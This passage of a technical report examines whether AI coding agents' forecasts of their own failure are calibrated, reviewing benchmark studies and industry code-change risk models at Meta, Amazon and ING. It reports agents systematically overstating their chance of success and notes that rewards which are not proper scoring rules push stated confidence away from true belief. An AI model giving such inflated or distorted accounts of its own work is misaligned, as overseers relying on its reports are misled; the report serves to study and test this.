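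The case for leaving proper scoring rules is strongest when the output only triggers an alarm. If the software either sends a change to review or merges it, and nobody sees or stores the number behind that decision, calibration has no practical value. The company can then use outcome weights, balanced training data or any other method that lowers the total cost of needless reviews and missed failures. It must measure that cost on ordinary changes, including those that didn't fail, or an agent that always raises the alarm will score best. It should also call the number an alarm score rather than a probability. Before anyone uses the score to plan staffing or set a different threshold, the company must recalibrate it on real outcomes.

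## What published tests of agents show about rare failures

Researchers have mostly tested agents' forecasts on tasks that the agents usually fail. Companies that track rare outages use models to score code changes. They have published how well those models rank changes, but not whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. The evidence on calibration therefore comes from different studies than the evidence on rare failures.

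### Coding agents that forecast success and failed

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark whose tasks need changes to about four files on average. Three models attempted each task. Separate agents, each built on the same model as the agent doing the work, estimated the probability that the attempt would succeed. They could read the code but not run it. They gave estimates before the work began, at three points during the work, and after seeing the finished patch.

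After the work, the average estimate of success for GPT-5.2-Codex was 73%, and the actual success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows these figures as failure rates and adds a second version of the review, in which the prompt told the agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Mean failure forecast | Attempts that failed | Observed-to-expected ratio | ECE, ordinary review | ECE, bug-finding review |
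|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 27% | 65% | 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23% | 78% | 3.4 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 73% | 1.9 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

One patch that failed added a field to the list that a book catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it a 15% chance of failure, while the bug-finding reviewer gave it 75% after noticing that a later step would drop the field.

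Such catches don't explain the whole improvement. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding prompt raised the failure forecast by 12 percentage points on patches that failed and by 11 on patches that worked, so it raised forecasts overall without helping the agent tell the two groups apart. For the other two models, forecasts rose more on the patches that failed, but with so few tasks the difference could be chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

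The best Brier score for forecasts made before or after the work was 0.26, from Claude Opus 4.5 with the bug-finding prompt. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by saying 50% every time. Asking several models doesn't help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether an attempt would pass, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of failure rose from 42% to 83% between one quarter and three quarters of the way through the work, but it rose more on attempts that succeeded (46 percentage points) than on attempts that failed (38).

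In one test, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average failure probability of 1% before starting, but 78 of the 100 attempts failed. A very low forecast from an untested agent may therefore carry no information about the risk.

Newer models are also too optimistic. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict success on command-line tasks before they began, and all of them overestimated it, by 13 to 38 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 to 41 on a harder one. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks that require acting in a physical or simulated environment. Even after the tasks were over, the models' expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.09 and 0.35. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities.

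### How rescaling produced an ECE of 0.01

Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't improve how well forecasts rank tasks, and the AUROC of those reviews was 0.58, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.70. When forecasts are almost unrelated to outcomes, Platt scaling fits a nearly flat line and gives almost every task the average failure rate, here about 65%. At the company, the same procedure would produce the agent that always predicts 1%.

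The ECE of 0.01 is also suspiciously low. With 100 tasks and a true failure rate of 65%, a forecaster who correctly says 65% every time has an average ECE of about 0.04 from sampling noise alone. Fitting the scaling to the same tasks it is scored on can easily produce a lower value, because the fit makes the average forecast equal the observed rate. The paper doesn't report fitting the scaling on separate tasks, so 0.01 shouldn't be treated as an estimate of the rescaled agent's ECE on new tasks.

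### Training an agent to forecast its own outcome

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the forecasts instead of correcting them afterwards. The agent was a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tested mainly on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the episode would succeed, as a whole number from 0 to 100. It attempted each training task six times. The reward for each stated confidence was a Brier score against the outcome of that attempt, plus some extra terms.

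On 128 new tasks, the ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version. The share of tasks the agent solved hardly changed.

Most of that drop came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara acknowledges. About 80% of episodes failed, and because failed episodes ran longer, they contained about 94% of all steps. Training raised the agent's average failure forecast from 53% to between 84% and 92%. The Brier score over all steps improved from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but a constant forecast of the base rate would have scored in the same range.

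The first three steps give slightly better evidence. On those steps, the trained versions scored 0.137 to 0.157, while the constant forecast would score about 0.15 to 0.16. Of the 10% of early steps where the trained agent was most confident, 56% to 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training and 20% overall.

One of the extra terms would do real damage if failures were rare. Two of the four versions added a bonus of $0.4c(1-c)$ for a stated confidence of $c$, to keep the agent away from 0% and 100%. The Brier reward is then no longer proper. An agent that believes the risk of failure is $q$ gets its best expected reward by reporting

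$$\frac{q+0.2}{1.4}$$

At the test's 94% failure rate, this gives 82%, close to the 84% that these two versions averaged. For a change with a 1% risk, the best report would be 15%, which is fifteen times the true risk, although the same distortion matters little when most attempts fail.

### Episode length and task difficulty

The agent's ranking of steps improved too, but much of the ranking signal had little to do with foresight, since an episode still running after 25 steps has probably gone wrong. In a separate experiment on recorded episodes from three environments, Hathidara predicted the outcome from only the step number and the length of the agent's output. This simple rule reached an AUROC of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, compared with 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 for the trained agent's confidence, so the rule had the higher AUROC in two of the three environments.

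To remove the effect of episode length, Hathidara compared only the first three steps of each episode, where the step number doesn't help predict the outcome. Training in ALFWorld raised the AUROC for these steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mostly because the agent learned to recognize hard tasks sooner. Training made no detectable difference in how well the forecasts distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task, though only 15 to 20 tasks had both. In a second game, TextWorld, early forecasts got better at making this distinction, but the experiment couldn't show whether the calibration reward was responsible.

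A company that asks for one forecast per merged change avoids the problem of episode length, but the changes still vary in difficulty. If payment changes fail more often than documentation edits, an agent can get a good AUROC just by distinguishing the two. The company can check for this by comparing the agent's forecasts with the past failure rate for each kind of change.

The training method would also work poorly when failures are rare. Training used 480 groups of six attempts. At a failure rate of 1%, those 2,880 attempts would contain about 29 failures, and 94% of the groups would have none. Hathidara trained on 45 tasks chosen because the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at them. Choosing tasks that way would help with rare failures too, but it produces an enriched sample, from which the agent would learn the wrong base rate.

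### Why similar rankings don't mean similar probabilities

Hathidara also compared six forms of reward on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Three were proper scores (Brier, logarithmic and spherical), one was the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, one rewarded only the ranking, and one rewarded good decisions about when to go ahead. Agents given these rewards had AUROCs from 0.820 to 0.882, with overlapping intervals, while an agent rewarded only for the task had an AUROC of 0.559. Hathidara concluded that having some calibration term matters more than its form.

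That holds for ranking, which is all that AUROC measures, but the six rewards push the probabilities themselves toward different values. The proper scores reward forecasts that match the agent's true belief, while the absolute difference rewards forecasts of 0% or 100%. The ranking reward is the same whether a forecast is 4% or 40%, as long as riskier cases get higher numbers.

A further run with the ranking reward shows how far apart the two qualities can be:

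| Agent's failure forecast | Mean forecast | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 14% | 67% |
| Above 20%, up to 80% | 39% | 80% |

The two probabilities are in the right order, but both are far too low. Hathidara doesn't report ECE or Brier scores for the six rewards side by side, so the experiment can't show whether the proper rewards gave better probabilities.

The rankings might also stop being similar at a different base rate. If nearly all changes have a low risk, an agent that fully minimizes the absolute difference will predict 0% for all of them, so its predictions will no longer rank them by risk.

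### What 100 tasks would show at a 1% failure rate

A test the size of the one by Kaddour and colleagues works when most attempts fail, because 65 or more failures are plenty to expose an average forecast that is half the true rate or less. At a failure rate of 1%, the same 100 tasks would produce one failure on average:

| Failures in 100 tasks | Chance | What the evaluator could conclude |
|---|---|---|
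| 0 | 37% | The true rate is probably below 3%; AUROC is undefined |
| 1 | 37% | The true rate is between 0.03% and 5.4%; AUROC depends on the rank of one task |
| 2 or more | 26% | A forecast of 0.1% for every task is too low |

The test would have only about a one in four chance of catching an agent that understates the risk tenfold. If only one task fails, an agent that ranks tasks at random has a one in five chance of an AUROC above 0.8. The test would still catch a gross overstatement. An agent that forecast failure at 27% on average, as GPT-5.2-Codex did, would predict 27 failures when only one or two would occur.

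The overconfidence in these results may not carry over to tasks that rarely fail. The agents looked overconfident because they forecast failure rates of 23% to 39% and actually failed 65% to 78% of the time. The same forecasts would be far too pessimistic for merged changes with a 1% risk of failure. In *Blind Spots*, models lowered their predictions of success on the harder benchmark, but by less than their actual success fell. If forecasts generally change too little with difficulty, agents will understate risk on hard tasks and overstate it on safe ones, and nobody can tell from hard benchmarks where the switch occurs.

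The failures also differ in kind. On SWE-bench Pro, an attempt fails if it doesn't solve the task. Most failed patches would never reach users, because a test or a reviewer would stop them. An incident comes from a change that looked correct to everyone, probably including the agent, so skill at spotting unfinished work may not help an agent much to predict incidents.

At a 1% failure rate, it would take 6,500 tasks to get as many failures as GPT-5.2-Codex had. The forecasts would be affordable, at about $3,400 in total, because a bug-finding review cost 52 cents. It would be harder to find 6,500 realistic tasks for which someone will later know whether the change caused harm.

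### Code-change models at Meta

Large companies do have outcomes on that scale. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on Meta's code changes from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested them on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, of which 305 caused an outage. Their only measure was the share of all outages that fell among the changes a model ranked riskiest. The best model, a language model trained on past code changes, put 42% of the outages in its riskiest tenth of changes. Meta's existing logistic regression put 28% there. The language model did about as well on 160 outages in another part of the company, from code it had not trained on.

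The published percentages are enough to work out how often changes in each part of the ranking failed:

| Position in the ranking | Changes | Outages | Outage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,053 | 80 | 0.88% |
| Next 5% | 9,053 | 49 | 0.54% |
| Next 40% | 72,421 | 141 | 0.19% |
| Safest 50% | 90,526 | 35 | 0.04% |

Changes in the riskiest group fail more than twenty times as often as those in the safest, so the grouping is useful, but more than 99% of the changes in the riskiest group are harmless. Meta could use the four groups' failure rates as forecasts for later changes and compare them with what happens. It has enough data, because 305 failures are enough to estimate the ratio of observed to expected failures to within about 12%. The paper doesn't report such a check. The model's raw scores would fail it, because one in six of its training examples was a failure, far above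 the real rate.

The 2026 follow-up by Liu and colleagues tests whether the model can show engineers which lines to inspect. When the model highlighted two blocks of code per change, they covered the faulty lines in 54% of the outages that experts had labelled. The paper doesn't test whether the model's scores are accurate as probabilities.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) is a second follow-up, and it is closer to the company's situation because AI agents made many of the changes. It describes RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes without waiting for a human reviewer. The 535,290 changes RADAR had reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. Part of the difference comes from selection, since RADAR only accepts changes that already look safe.

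Adams and colleagues use "calibration" differently from this report, to mean choosing a risk threshold. They moved the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. These percentiles rank changes by risk but don't give the risk of any change. They also don't publish an absolute incident rate. If other changes failed at the 0.17% rate of the 2023 test set, RADAR's changes would have caused about 18 incidents, and the figure of one fiftieth would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.6.

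RADAR also uses a language model that reads each change and must be at least "8 out of 10" confident before it accepts one. This stated confidence decides real cases, but the paper doesn't report how often changes rated 8, 9 and 10 went wrong, which the company in the running example would want to know. Another RADAR check admits a type of automated change only if that type has caused no incidents in 60 days. By the rule of three, it would take nearly 1,800 changes without an incident to show that a type is no worse than a base rate of 0.17%.

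### Amazon Prime Video and ING

Kurup and colleagues tested their models on 2,980 changes at Prime Video, 149 of which had caused an incident. Their best model flagged about 127 changes, and 117 of those had caused an incident. Its precision (the share of flags that were right) was 93%, and its recall (the share of incident-causing changes it found) was 79%. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the same changes. It found almost as many of the incident-causing changes, but flagged roughly 740 changes in total.

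The study didn't measure calibration, and two features of its test probably inflate the precision. The data were split at random instead of by date, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was judging. The risky changes also came from the 40 software packages that had the most of them.

Precision would also be lower for rarer failures. The best model wrongly flagged about 0.33% of harmless changes. With the same error rates, its precision would fall to 71% at a base rate of 1%, and to 29% at Meta's base rate of 0.17%.

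Scores presented as probabilities can be far from the actual rate of failure. In *Learning from Change*, Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) studied 175,000 system changes at the Dutch bank ING, 2.4% of which caused a serious incident. Their models gave each change a score from 0 to 100, meant as the probability of an incident. They then chose the threshold that worked best for each model, which was 99 for one, 98 for another and 17 for a third. About 2% of the changes that scored above 99 on the first model caused an incident. Kapel and colleagues sensibly advise engineers to treat the scores as a ranking.

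They define their headline measure, weighted recall, as the share of all changes that the model classified correctly, so a model can score well by flagging nothing. The best model scored 93%. A model that flagged nothing would score about 98%, or around 90% after allowing for the extra weight they give to serious incidents. Gilbert made the same objection to the scoring of Finley's tornado forecasts in 1884.

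| Study | Base rate | Test set | Main measures | Calibration measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abreu and colleagues | 0.17% | 181,052 later changes | Share of outages among the riskiest changes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | About 0.2% | Outages labelled by experts | Share with the faulty lines highlighted | No |
| Adams and colleagues | Not published | 535,290 changes in use | Incidents and reversals relative to other changes | No |
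| Kurup and colleagues | 5% | 2,980 changes, split at random | Precision, recall, F1 | No |
| Kapel and colleagues | 2.4% | 30,000 later changes | Precision, weighted recall, F2, AUROC | No |

### No agent study found below 5%

A short search of preprints in December 2026 found no study that measured the calibration of an agent's own forecasts where fewer than 5% of its actions failed. The search may have missed one.

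Two papers study related questions. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) trains a separate model to predict when an agent will fail, and describes its tests as including settings where failures are rare. But its method normally intervenes only when the predicted chance of failure is above 60%, so the paper mainly tests something other than whether a forecast of 1% is right. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies failures so rare that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce none. It estimates how often a model fails, as OpenAI's deployment simulation does, but doesn't ask the model for a forecast.

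### Questions for judging a new claim

Someone will probably announce an agent with calibrated forecasts of rare failures before long. These questions should help to judge the claim:

1. What counted as a failure? Unsolved benchmark tasks are poor evidence about incidents.
2. How many failures were there, and from how many separate tasks? Thousands of steps from the same hundred episodes still have only a hundred outcomes.
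3. Was the failure rate in the test the same as in ordinary use? If someone selected or duplicated failures, the forecasts need correcting before anyone checks them.
4. How many forecasts were below 1%, and how many of those cases failed? An agent can be well calibrated between 20% and 80% and still be wrong by a factor of ten at the bottom.
5. Did the agent beat a constant forecast of the base rate on a proper score? Did it also beat the past failure rate for each kind of action?
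6. If someone rescaled the forecasts, did they test the result on later cases?
7. Did training reward anything besides the true belief, such as a bonus for avoiding extreme numbers?
8. Did engineers block or repair changes because of the forecasts? If so, how did the evaluator fill in the missing outcomes?
9. Does "calibrated" mean that stated probabilities matched observed frequencies, or only that someone tuned a threshold?
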